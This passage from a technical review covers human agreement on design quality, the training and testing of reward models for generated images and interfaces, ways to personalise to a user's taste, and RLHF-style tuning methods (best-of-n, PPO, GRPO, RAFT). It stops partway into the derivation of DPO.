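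Other work finds the same pattern. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professionals rated interfaces from 1 to 5, and alpha was highest for layout (0.43) and lowest for colour (0.33). In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals made about 15,000 judgements and agreed more on whether an output followed the prompt than on its visual appeal. One reviewer found an advertising image stylish, like luxury fashion photography, while another found it cheap. This benchmark shares two authors and a recruitment network with *TASTE*, so its support is not fully independent.

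Designers can agree almost completely when the question is narrow enough. In *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026), two professional designers checked generated images for identity (whether two pictures show the same subject) and for consistency across a set. Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to alpha but for two judges, was 0.93 for identity and 0.89 for consistency. But designers can still disagree on a question that sounds factual. The designers in *TASTE* also flagged images containing things the brief had not asked for, and alpha was only 0.14 in one group and 0.17 in the other. Some designers called 3% of images seriously wrong and others 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether something was a minor fault or no fault, so clearer instructions might have helped.

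The researchers found no sign of rival camps. Cycles appeared for 6 to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion. The rate was below the 21% expected from random answers for all nine criteria, and significantly below it for four. They conclude that the designers share a weak common ranking. The cycles alone can't establish this, because checking for cycles can miss a split into two camps. The agreement between individual designers is more informative. In each group, one person agreed less with the others on nearly every criterion. With only five people in a group, that person could be careless, or could be the group's only member of a camp that makes up a fifth of the profession.

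### How well should a scorer do?

*TASTE* also tested whether nine existing models could pick the image that most of the five designers preferred. Three were scorers trained on people's reactions to images, and six were general vision-language models with up to 33 billion parameters. Their accuracy ranged from 0.499 to 0.543, where guessing gives 0.5. The best, HPSv2.1, was trained on more than 640,000 comparisons of generated images, so even that many general image preferences helped little here. The worst, LAION-Aesthetic-V2, doesn't take the brief as input. It scored 0.411, worse than guessing, on whether the requested text was correct.

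The six vision-language models scored low because they often chose the same position both times when the researchers showed each pair in both orders. This happened in 44 to 87% of pairs, depending on the model, and the scoring treated these pairs as half right, which pulls the average towards 0.5. When a model chose the same image both times, it matched the designers 55 to 66% of the time, though those were probably the easier pairs. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, so the result doesn't show how well the best current judges would do.

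They then trained a small network on the designers' votes, on top of a frozen image-and-text model. The network reached 0.611, and the researchers conclude that it is 13 points short of human level because their figure for a single designer is 0.741. That figure is misleading, however, because it measures each designer against a majority that includes that designer's own vote.

The effect follows from the vote splits. On a 4–1 pair, four of the five designers match the majority, so the average designer scores 0.8. On a 3–2 pair, the average is 0.6. Leaving out the designer's own vote changes only the 3–2 pairs. If the designer is one of the three, the other four are tied 2–2, which counts as half, and if the designer is one of the two, the other four split 3–1 against that designer, which counts as zero. The average on these pairs therefore falls to 3/5 × 1/2, or 0.3.

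| Vote | Share of pairs | Designer's score, own vote included | Designer's score, own vote left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

Five people choosing by coin toss would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on about 6%, 31% and 63% of pairs. Their average agreement with the majority would be 0.688 if each person's own vote counted toward that majority, and exactly 0.5 if it didn't. Counting people's own votes therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.5 and 0.741.

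It would still be wrong to say that the scorer, at 0.611, beats the average designer at 0.602. The scorer had to match the majority of five, and the left-out designer the majority of four, with ties. To compare them fairly, both have to predict the same four people. The scorer was right on 65.3% of the 5–0 pairs, 60.0% of the 4–1 pairs and 60.2% of the 3–2 pairs. Removing one vote at a time turns three-fifths of the 3–2 cases into ties, and its overall score becomes

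$$0.173 \times 0.653 + 0.361 \times 0.600 + 0.466 \times (0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.602) \approx 0.58$$

This assumes that the pairs in the scorer's test split in the same proportions as the whole dataset. Under that assumption, the scorer is about two points behind the average designer instead of 13. Most of the remaining difference is on the clearest cases. When four designers agree, the fifth agrees with them about 71% of the time and the scorer about 64%.

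The scorer is less useful than this suggests. Its accuracy is the highest of several versions compared on the same held-out pairs, so it would probably be slightly lower on new pairs. The scorer also takes two images together as input, whereas a reward model has to score one design by itself. The best version that scored designs individually reached an accuracy of 0.583, or about 0.56 when it had to predict four designers' choices.

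The left-out designer's score of 0.60 is a benchmark for a scorer to beat, not an upper limit. An individual designer's vote contains noise that a model can average out after learning from many votes, so a good scorer should be able to predict a panel better than any one of its members.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this comparison. It leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person better represents the rest of the group. The test supports using the model if it does better than at least half of the people, after a small allowance for its lower cost. Everyone must judge the same items, which design projects often can't afford. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human judgements for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that agreement among them doesn't fall by more than a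 set margin. About 100 items are often enough.

With a larger panel, a team can avoid the own-vote problem by splitting the judges into two groups. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for emotion labels, estimating the best possible score from one group and testing models on the other. Under this procedure, a score above the estimated limit is a warning of a problem, such as test answers leaking into training. The 20 designers in Peng and colleagues' study would make two groups of ten.

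### One score, several scores or one for each person

The cheapest way to handle disagreement is to average everyone. Averaging removes noise, and a standard formula predicts how quickly. If single ratings have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In *AUV-Bench*, averaging three professionals' judgments raised reliability from 0.33–0.43 to 0.60–0.69, as the formula predicts. If reliability starts at 0.25, roughly the level of agreement on phone screens, a team would need 12 designers per pair to reach 0.8.

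But averaging can't settle a real difference in taste. If 55% of designers prefer a dark screen and a team records only the winner, the pair counts as much as one that 95% agreed on. A generator tuned on such data could make nearly every screen dark, although almost half the designers wanted light ones. Keeping the vote shares reduces this risk. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 55–45 vote implies a score difference of only 0.2, compared with 2.9 for a 95–5 vote. This requires a reasonably large panel, however. When *TASTE* replaced majority winners with vote shares from five designers, accuracy hardly changed.

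They also gave more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed, and suggest weighting the designers themselves in a similar way, so that the two outlying designers would count for less. Giving less weight to pairs that nobody can agree on seems harmless, but doing the same to a person is riskier, because a designer who keeps disagreeing may have noticed something that the others overlook, such as poor contrast.

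Keeping criteria separate also lets the reward treat them differently. Hopkins and colleagues argue that a model should be reliably correct where professionals agree and remain steerable where they don't. For a poster, the reward could give correct text a large weight and leave the choice of colours to whoever writes the prompt. But splitting the question does not create agreement. In *TASTE*, the four separate questions about appearance each produced slightly less agreement than the overall preference. The gain in agreement came from questions with a checkable answer.

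The last option is to learn each person's taste. Peng and colleagues conclude that pooled data hides what individuals want. *TASTE* seems to contradict them, recommending a single pooled model because its designers don't fall into groups with distinct tastes that separate models could learn. The level of agreement doesn't explain the difference, since the *TASTE* designers agreed less on overall preference (58%) than the designers who judged phone screens (62%).

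The two studies mostly addressed different questions. *TASTE* looked for groups with incompatible rankings and never trained a model on one designer. Peng and colleagues trained models on individuals and say that a larger sample might reveal clusters of designers with similar tastes. Both results can hold if designers share a weak common ranking and each consistently departs from it in their own way. *TASTE* also used images from four generators and narrow questions tied to a brief, while Peng and colleagues asked which screen was better overall, leaving each designer to decide what mattered most.

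For a generator that has to serve everyone, the evidence favours pooling judgements and keeping the checkable criteria separate. The system can account for personal taste afterwards, when it chooses which of several generated designs to show. The team then doesn't have to tune a generator for each user, and a wrong guess about someone's taste leads only to one poor choice of screen.

### Learning one person's taste from a few questions

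No user will judge 360 pairs before seeing a first screen. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* cuts the number to eight, which takes two to three minutes, by assuming that a new user resembles some mixture of earlier ones. Every earlier user starts with the same weight. After each answer, Bayes' rule raises the weights of those who would probably have answered the same way:

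$$w_{\text{new}}(u) = \frac{w_{\text{old}}(u)\,P_u}{\sum_{v} w_{\text{old}}(v)\,P_v}$$

Here $w(u)$ is the weight of earlier user $u$, and $P_u$ is the probability that $u$ would have given the new user's latest answer. Dividing by the sum over all earlier users $v$ keeps the total weight at 1. The method picks the pair whose answer should, on average, most reduce the uncertainty about which earlier users the new user resembles.

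Suppose there are two earlier users with equal weights. If both would choose the same screen from a pair, the new user's choice on that pair doesn't change the weights. On another pair, one would choose the dark screen with 80% probability and the other with 20%. If the new user picks the dark screen, the weights change from 50–50 to 80–20, and the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

In a test that treated each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user, eight such questions raised accuracy from 61.1% to 62.1%, or about one more correct prediction in 120 pairs. The results of a live study with 12 new users look stronger. For each request, a generator produced 16 screens using the user's written description of their taste, and the model chose one. Users preferred the model's choices in 60% of comparisons. The win rate was 51% for a general-purpose model that chose from the same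 16 screens using the same description, and 41% for screens generated without any information about the user.

The study did not test the same selector without the eight answers, so its results don't show how much of the win rate came from accounting for personal taste and how much from a good pooled model. Since pooling supplied nearly all of the accuracy in the earlier test, it may well account for most of the win rate too.

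Where there are no earlier users to draw on, the system has to learn a taste from scratch. Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, describe each picture by a list of numerical features, $\phi$, and a person's taste by a weight for each feature. The person picks the best of $K$ pictures. If all of them are about equally likely to win, the information in one such question is approximately

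$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{q=1}^{K} \phi_q \phi_q^{\top} - \bar{\phi}\,\bar{\phi}^{\top}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the pictures' features. This matrix measures how widely the pictures differ. Four similar sunny landscapes reveal very little, so the method plans a series of questions that together cover as many relevant differences as possible.

Schacht and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users. A language model chose among four pictures according to an assigned style, such as "watercolour" or "noir". The learned weights predicted about 60% of its later choices, compared with 25% for guessing, even when trained on only 60 choices. When there were few questions, choosing them at random gave worse predictions. A simulated user with one clear style in mind is presumably much easier to learn than a designer who weighs several things at once.

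*Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) argues that the way of asking should also suit the task and the person. A user who wants a particular picture may not need a model of their taste. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks about one visual feature at a time, such as the main element of an app icon, and shows an example image for each answer. It chooses each feature by multiplying the uncertainty about the user's answer by the feature's importance to the result. It then writes the answers into the prompt.

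In a study with 128 people, those who used the system rated the match between image and intention 19.8% higher than those who wrote prompts by hand. The formula for choosing questions seems to have contributed little to this gain. On simulated professional tasks such as posters and logos, similarity to the target image was 0.47 with the original prompt, 0.60 when a language model made up its own questions, and 0.61 with the formula.

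## Training the reward model

A generator that serves many people needs a reward model trained on pooled judgements. Most teams train it with the Bradley–Terry model.

### From choices to scores

Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of design $y$ for prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people prefer design A to design B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

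Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes lower values better. Each pair then contributes the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

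where $y^+$ is the preferred design and $y^-$ the rejected one.

Suppose the model gives the checkout screen with the large total a score of 2 and the one with the small grey total a score of 1. If the designer preferred the large total, the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, it would be 1.31. The size of the correction is one minus the probability that the model gave to the designer's choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The corrections are therefore largest for the pairs that the model gets wrong. The loss never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart long after their order is right.

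The formula can also convert a preference rate into a score gap. If 62.4% of people prefer one screen, the gap is ln(0.624/0.376), or about 0.51. Designers in the study by Peng and colleagues also agreed with each other 62.4% of the time, but a gap of 0.51 doesn't follow from that agreement rate. If each of two designers picks the higher-scoring screen with probability $p$, they agree when both pick it or both miss it, so the probability of agreement is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For 62.4% agreement, $p$ has to be about 75%, which means a gap of about 1.1 if all pairs are equally hard. The gap would be 0.51 only if one of the two designers always picked the higher-scoring screen.

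Only differences between scores for the same prompt affect the loss. Adding 5 to every checkout screen's score and subtracting 3 from every login screen's score would leave the loss unchanged. A checkout screen that scores 2.1 is therefore not necessarily better than a login screen that scores 1.4, and no particular score means "good enough to publish". Two generators' average scores are comparable only if both used the same prompts.

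Training a reward model to judge layouts against a fixed standard requires different labels. In *Uni-Layout*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark each of 100,000 generated layouts as qualified or unqualified, then trained a model to predict the mark. The model outputs the probability that a layout qualifies, which means the same thing for a poster as for a document page. Such labels take a lot of work to collect because the annotators have to share a standard. The annotators here had more than five years of experience in graphic design and followed detailed guidelines. A second team checked every label, and senior auditors sent back batches with more than 2% errors.

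### Variants of the loss

Wu and colleagues trained their scorer of web pages with a margin loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected screens. Once the preferred screen leads by the margin $m$, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training. This is useful with a few hundred pairs, where the Bradley–Terry loss would keep widening gaps that are already in the right direction. However, the gaps no longer translate into probabilities. The Apple paper gives the formula with the signs of the two scores reversed, as $\max(0, s^+ - s^- + m)$, which would train the scorer to give the preferred screen the lower score. This is almost certainly a misprint, since generators tuned with the scorer improved.

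Peng and colleagues used a larger margin for "much better" than for "better". With a single margin for both, the accuracy of the models trained on one designer's labels fell from 60.2% to 57.2%, no better than the pooled model's, so their advantage depended on the strength labels. Because designers differed so much in how often they answered "much better", a team that pools such labels should probably rescale each person's answers first.

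Soft labels suit split votes. If a share $p$ of the judges preferred the first design and the model predicts $\hat p$, the loss is

$$L = -p \log \hat p - (1-p)\log(1-\hat p)$$

The loss is lowest when $\hat p$ equals $p$, so a narrow vote produces only a small gap between the scores. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) used an equivalent loss for ties, counting them as 50–50. In their pilot, allowing ties improved agreement and users' engagement. Peng and colleagues left out the neutral answer to bring out slight preferences.

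A team can also train a reward model to score each criterion separately. *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for image editing, where one version may look better and another have fewer distorted shapes, so that choosing a single winner would be arbitrary. Annotators looked at several versions of each edit and picked the best and the worst for each criterion, skipping any criterion on which the versions hardly differed. The trained model picked the annotators' winner in 80 to 84% of pairs for match to the prompt and 71 to 72% for aesthetics. Both figures would be lower on ordinary pairs, because these pairs set the best version against the worst. The extra labelling is worthwhile when the team isn't yet sure how to weigh the criteria, because the team can change the weights without collecting new judgements.

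### Three kinds of scorer

Starting from an image–text encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, takes the least compute. CLIP converts a picture and a text into two lists of numbers. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score for how well the picture matches the text. To make a reward model, developers continue training CLIP until preferred designs match their descriptions better than rejected ones, or add a small scoring layer on top. Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model in less than an hour on eight GPUs.

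Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) built *UIClip*, a scorer of app and web screens, on the smallest version of CLIP, which has 151 million parameters and takes images of only 224 by 224 pixels. For long screens, they shrink the shorter side to 224 pixels, slide a window along the longer side and average the results. On a phone screen 390 points wide, this leaves 12-point text about seven pixels high, so a scorer like this can detect a crowded page but may miss a total in small grey text.

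Encoders also differ in quality. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared CLIP with a version of BLIP that relates parts of the text to parts of the picture before computing a score. Trained on judgements for 1,000 prompts, the BLIP version predicted people's choices 63.1% of the time. The CLIP version needed 8,000 prompts to reach 63.0%.

The second option is to fine-tune a vision-language model, a chat model that accepts pictures. Lu and colleagues started from LLaVA, an open model that judged 50.6% of the layouts correctly before training. Training on the labels raised this to 77.8%, and several additions brought it to 85.5%. One addition was training the model to write out its reasoning in four steps, from a first glance to a verdict. When scoring, it skips the reasoning and returns only the probability.

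Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to compare two pictures. The prompt states the editing task and the criterion and asks whether the first picture is better, and the probability of "yes" is the reward. They trained the model on each pair in both orders, which should reduce position bias, which *TASTE* found in untuned models. The model can't score a single design, so during tuning they compare each new picture with one from the reference model.

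The third option is to prompt a general-purpose model to judge designs, without training it. This is a form of AI feedback, which replaces a person's judgements with a model's. Anthropic popularised the idea in 2022 with Constitutional AI, which used a language model's comparisons to train a chat assistant to avoid harmful answers. A team can use the judge's scores directly as rewards, or have it label pairs of designs and train a smaller reward model on those labels. Training the smaller model is cheaper when tuning needs hundreds of thousands of scores.

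How much a trained scorer improves on a prompted one seems to depend on what it has to predict. On the phone screens, GPT-5 predicted 58.9% of individual designers' choices when the prompt included eight of the designer's earlier judgements, almost as many as the personal versions of UIClip. On the layouts that Lu and colleagues collected, GPT-4o was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for their trained model. The layout annotators shared a standard that a model could learn from their labels, whereas the designers who judged phone screens did not. Prompted judges have improved a great deal since GPT-4o, so the gap on layouts is probably smaller now. A team can check how well a current model does in an afternoon by prompting it with the team's own guidelines and comparing its answers with a few hundred labels.

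### From code to picture

When the generator writes code, the reward model usually sees only the rendered page. Wu and colleagues replace missing photographs with placeholders based on the image descriptions in the code.

When a designer revises a screen in a design program, the result is a picture with no code behind it, so a team can't use it directly to train a generator that writes code. But the team can train a reward model on the pictures from before and after the revision. The model can then score a screenshot of any page, which lets the team judge code by the page it produces.

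However, the screenshot doesn't show what an error message looks like, how the page adapts to another screen size or whether a screen reader can read it. Wu and colleagues told their generator not to use JavaScript, which ruled out most interactive behaviour. They also cut off all code after 4,096 tokens, which was enough to produce the opening view. Their human judges saw only that view, so faults further down the page would not have affected their judgments.

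Rendering also adds noise to the scores, because the same code may score higher or lower depending on how the placeholder photographs turn out. Using the same photographs for both versions in a comparison would remove some of this noise.

For layouts, Lu and colleagues gave their scorer both the coordinates of every box as text and a picture showing the boxes as coloured blocks. Adding the picture raised accuracy from 79.9% to 82.5%. The coordinates give exact positions, which a scorer would otherwise have to estimate from pixels.

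### Scorers that others have trained

Many projects start from an existing scorer. The table describes three that are publicly available.

| Scorer | Judgements | Who judged | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs of images for 8,878 prompts | trained annotators from a data-labelling company | BLIP |
| PickScore | 583,747 comparisons for 37,523 prompts | 4,375 users of an image-generation app | a large CLIP |
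| UIClip | 2.3 million screenshots of intact and damaged web pages, plus 892 pairs of screens | a program for the web pages, 12 designers for the pairs | the smallest CLIP |

Xu and colleagues took prompts that people had typed into an image generator and asked annotators to rank four to nine pictures for each. The annotators first rated every picture for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and inspectors checked their work. Kirstain and colleagues instead let people use a free image generator and recorded which picture they kept from each pair. They argue that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they hoped to see.

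On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, PickScore predicted the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts, 61.1% for ImageReward and 66.7% for an early version of HPS, another such scorer. The researchers call PickScore's result superhuman, but its lead over the experts amounts to about 12 of 500 test examples, and the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the user had wanted. Ties earned half a point, so random answers scored 56.8%, and none of these figures are comparable with accuracies from tests without ties. PickScore often picked a prettier picture than plain CLIP did, sometimes one that followed the prompt less closely, which is a problem for a poster that has to carry the right date.

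HPSv2 kept the CLIP approach, while HPSv3 (2025) moved to a vision-language model. MPS (Multi-dimensional Preference Score) predicts preferences separately for several aspects of a picture, such as aesthetics and match to the prompt. All of these scorers learned mainly from illustrations and photo-like pictures, and the ones that *TASTE* tested did little better than guessing on graphic design.

UIClip is the exception, since its training data consists of screens. The designers who rated screens for it ranged from students who had taken graduate courses in interface design to people with eight years in industry. The best version picked the better screen in 75.1% of test pairs. Half of those pairs involved damaged web pages, on which it scored 87.1%, which implies a score of about 63% on the pairs that designers had judged. Adding the designers' ratings to the training data lowered the overall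 score to 73.9%, a difference of about five pairs out of 402. Apple's researchers and Peng and colleagues both started from a version trained without these ratings, to make the effect of their own data easier to see.

No single scorer has replaced this group in 2026, and the newer ones tend to be more specialised. PosterReward covers posters, and *Through the PRISM* (Gandhi, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) presents five small scorers, each for one principle of graphic design. Researchers still use the older data. *Personalize at Test Time* (October 2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded comparisons and tests it on 50 of that user's choices.

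### Learning from a few hundred judgements

A model with hundreds of millions of parameters can memorise a few hundred pairs without learning anything about design. Xu and colleagues' scorer quickly began to overfit even with more than 100,000 pairs. They got the best results when they froze 70% of the layers, leaving them unchanged during training. Researchers with less data freeze more layers. Apple's team and Peng's team both trained only the last layer.

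Freezing works only if the frozen layers already respond to the features that matter, and CLIP's don't. Wu, Peng and colleagues found that CLIP sometimes gave higher scores to pages with dark, unreadable backgrounds. They therefore trained it on examples of bad design that took almost no effort to make. A program visited nearly 300,000 web pages and took a screenshot of each. It then damaged the page in up to three random ways, such as swapping colours, shifting the spacing or fading the text into its background, and took a second screenshot. The original was labelled the better design. Some of these labels will be wrong, but too few to matter among millions of examples.

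The choice of loss affected accuracy as much as the data did. CLIP's usual training matches a random batch of pictures with their captions, and a batch rarely contains two versions of the same page. With that method alone, accuracy was 65.4%. A further round of training with the Bradley–Terry loss, which compared each page directly with its damaged version, raised accuracy to 75.1%.

Gandhi and colleagues damaged professional designs in a more controlled way. They made five versions of each of about 20,000 designs, each with one kind of fault: mismatched text and pictures, poor legibility, low contrast, crooked alignment or overlapping elements. They adapted an encoder to design by training it on about 420,000 captioned layouts, then froze it and trained one layer of weights to score designs for each fault. These scorers rate a random intact design above a random damaged one 80 to 83% of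 the time. The researchers suggest using the scorers as rewards but haven't tried it.

A reward model can learn about obvious faults from damaged pages, and designers' judgements are better used on subtle ones. The final training set needs examples of both, which is why Wu and colleagues mixed pairs labelled by UIClip with pairs labelled by designers. However, the new model will also miss any kind of fault that UIClip misses. Pages with faults that a program can confirm, such as text that runs off the screen, might be a safer source of bad examples.

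Wu and colleagues score each screenshot by comparing it with three texts, which describe a well-designed version of the requested screen, a poorly designed version and an empty screen. The score rises with similarity to the first text and falls with similarity to the other two. Without the third text, a blank page might score well because it has no visible faults.

### Testing the scorer before tuning

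The test set should contain prompts and designs that the scorer has never seen, and a random split of the pairs doesn't guarantee this. The 600 pairs that Peng and colleagues used came from 400 screens, each of which appeared in three pairs. With a random split, a scorer could do well by memorizing which screens usually win, so they kept all pairs that shared a screen on the same side of the split. Kirstain and colleagues went further and tested on one comparison per prompt, with every prompt from a different user.

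Published accuracy also goes out of date as generators improve. UIClip scored about 63% on its own designers' pairs in 2024 but 55.1% on the phone screens, which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated. The two groups of designers differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But newer generators rarely make the crude mistakes that UIClip was trained to recognise, so the ability to spot them is less useful for comparing designs. The test pairs should come from the generator that the team is about to tune.

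A scorer can have high overall accuracy and still react to the wrong thing. Damaged designs can also be used to test for this, because the fault in each one is known. Gandhi and colleagues first checked with 15 people that each kind of damage mostly affected the intended quality, although legibility and contrast tended to suffer together. Then they measured how far each model's ratings moved. Their own scorers reacted mainly to the fault they had been trained on, while GPT-4o marked damaged designs down on several principles at once. If GPT-4o's ratings had been used to reward better contrast, they would also have pushed the generator towards unrelated changes.

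Calibration is easy to check at the same time. Among pairs with a score gap of about 1, people should prefer the higher-scoring design about 73% of the time. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the scorer is overconfident and will exaggerate small improvements during tuning. For a pass/fail scorer, the average score should match the pass rate. Lu and colleagues trained one that gave GPT-4o's layouts an average score of 0.584, and human evaluators passed 56.9% of them.

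The most useful test checks the reward model on the designs it scores highest, because reinforcement learning pushes the generator towards them and mistakes there do more harm than mistakes on average pairs. Xu and colleagues had ImageReward select the best pictures from sets of 9, 25 or 64. People preferred its selections to random ones 77% of the time and to CLIP's 69% of the time. For the checkout screen, a team could generate 32 versions and ask designers to compare the top-scoring one with another chosen at random, without showing them the scores. Wu and colleagues trained their generator on pairs of this kind. A hundred or so of these comparisons would show how often the top-scoring screen is better, and how much the team could gain by generating several screens and keeping the best, without tuning the generator.

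## Tuning generators that write designs as code or tokens

Generating 32 screens and keeping the best one works without any tuning, but every user has to wait for all 32. Tuning moves most of that computation into training, so that the generator's first attempt is more likely to be good.

### The objective and its solution

RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected reward minus the KL penalty:

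$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy produces design $y$ for prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on designs that the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

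This problem has an exact solution. Each design's reference probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take the logarithm and solve for the reward, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

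Putting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

Suppose a generator can produce only three layouts of the checkout screen.

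| Layout | Reward | Reference probability | Solution with β = 1 | Solution with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grey total | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.002 |
| Large total, uneven spacing | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Large total, even spacing | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the probabilities in the table. With $\beta = 0.25$, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, so the third layout gets nearly all of the probability. The average reward rises from 0.5 for the reference model to 1.06 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.94 with $\beta = 0.25$.

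A small $\beta$ therefore makes the generator follow the reward model closely, with less variety in its designs. Nearly every shopper then gets the third layout, which is a good screen only if it deserves its score.

Doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too weak or too strong with another. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt has no effect, so it doesn't matter that the Bradley–Terry loss leaves that constant undetermined.

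The solution also makes unusual designs hard to reach. A layout that the reference model produces a thousand times less often than another must score $\beta \ln 1000$, or about $6.9\beta$, higher to become equally likely. A layout with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability regardless of its score.

### Approaching the solution from samples

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a real generator, because the sum covers every page it could write, so practical methods work from samples.

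Best-of-n sampling generates $n$ designs and keeps the one with the highest score. With four samples from the example above, the third layout is kept if it appears at least once, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^4$, or 0.34. Reaching 0.95 takes about 28 samples. The method suits teams that can't change the generator's weights, for instance because they rent a commercial model, but it has to generate and render $n$ designs for every request.

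PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changes the weights. Once the reward model has scored a batch of designs, training adjusts the probability of every token according to its advantage $A$, which measures how much better the design turned out than expected. To keep a few lucky designs from changing the policy too much, PPO limits each step. It maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

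where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the design, and clip keeps $\rho$ within the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token from a good design that started at a probability of 0.10 earns nothing more in that round once it passes 0.12.

The expectation comes from a value network, an extra model that predicts the final score from the part written so far. If the network works well, it shows where in the code a web page started to go wrong. But it has to predict how the finished page will look from half-written code. FloorPlan-LLaMa, a floor-plan generator, uses PPO.

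GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops the value network. The policy writes a group of designs for the same prompt, and each design's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four checkout screens with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. This normalization suits a Bradley–Terry reward model well because the model's scores are comparable only for the same prompt. But dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. If the scores are 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, perhaps because the last screen has a slightly better placeholder photograph, that screen gets an advantage of 1.7, the same as if it had scored 12.

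GRPO has become a common choice for design code. AesCoder, which writes web pages, uses it, and so do Shuai, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *PSDesigner*, whose model edits Photoshop files through tool calls. Their reward compares those calls with a recorded set of correct ones, so they use no reward model. They describe GRPO as a good balance between computation and performance, and DPO as stable but sometimes poor at generalising, based on their reading of earlier research rather than their own tests.

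A simpler way to use scores, called RAFT, is to fine-tune the generator repeatedly on its own best samples. *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) compared RAFT with GRPO on generators that write drawing code to reproduce a picture. GRPO, the more complex method, did not always score higher. For icons, RAFT raised similarity to the original from 89.2 to 96.6 out of 100, and GRPO raised it to 95.7. GRPO was slightly ahead on illustrations, at 92.9 against 92.2, and more clearly ahead on scientific diagrams.

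The same experiments suggest that tuning mostly makes a generator produce good outputs more often. When Kaduri and colleagues drew many samples per picture and kept the best, the gap between tuned and untuned generators narrowed. The solution above would predict this, since it only reweights designs that the reference model can already produce.

### Learning directly from pairs

DPO follows from the formula for the reward. In the Bradley–Terry loss, which subtracts one reward from the other, the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy that is being trained gives the loss

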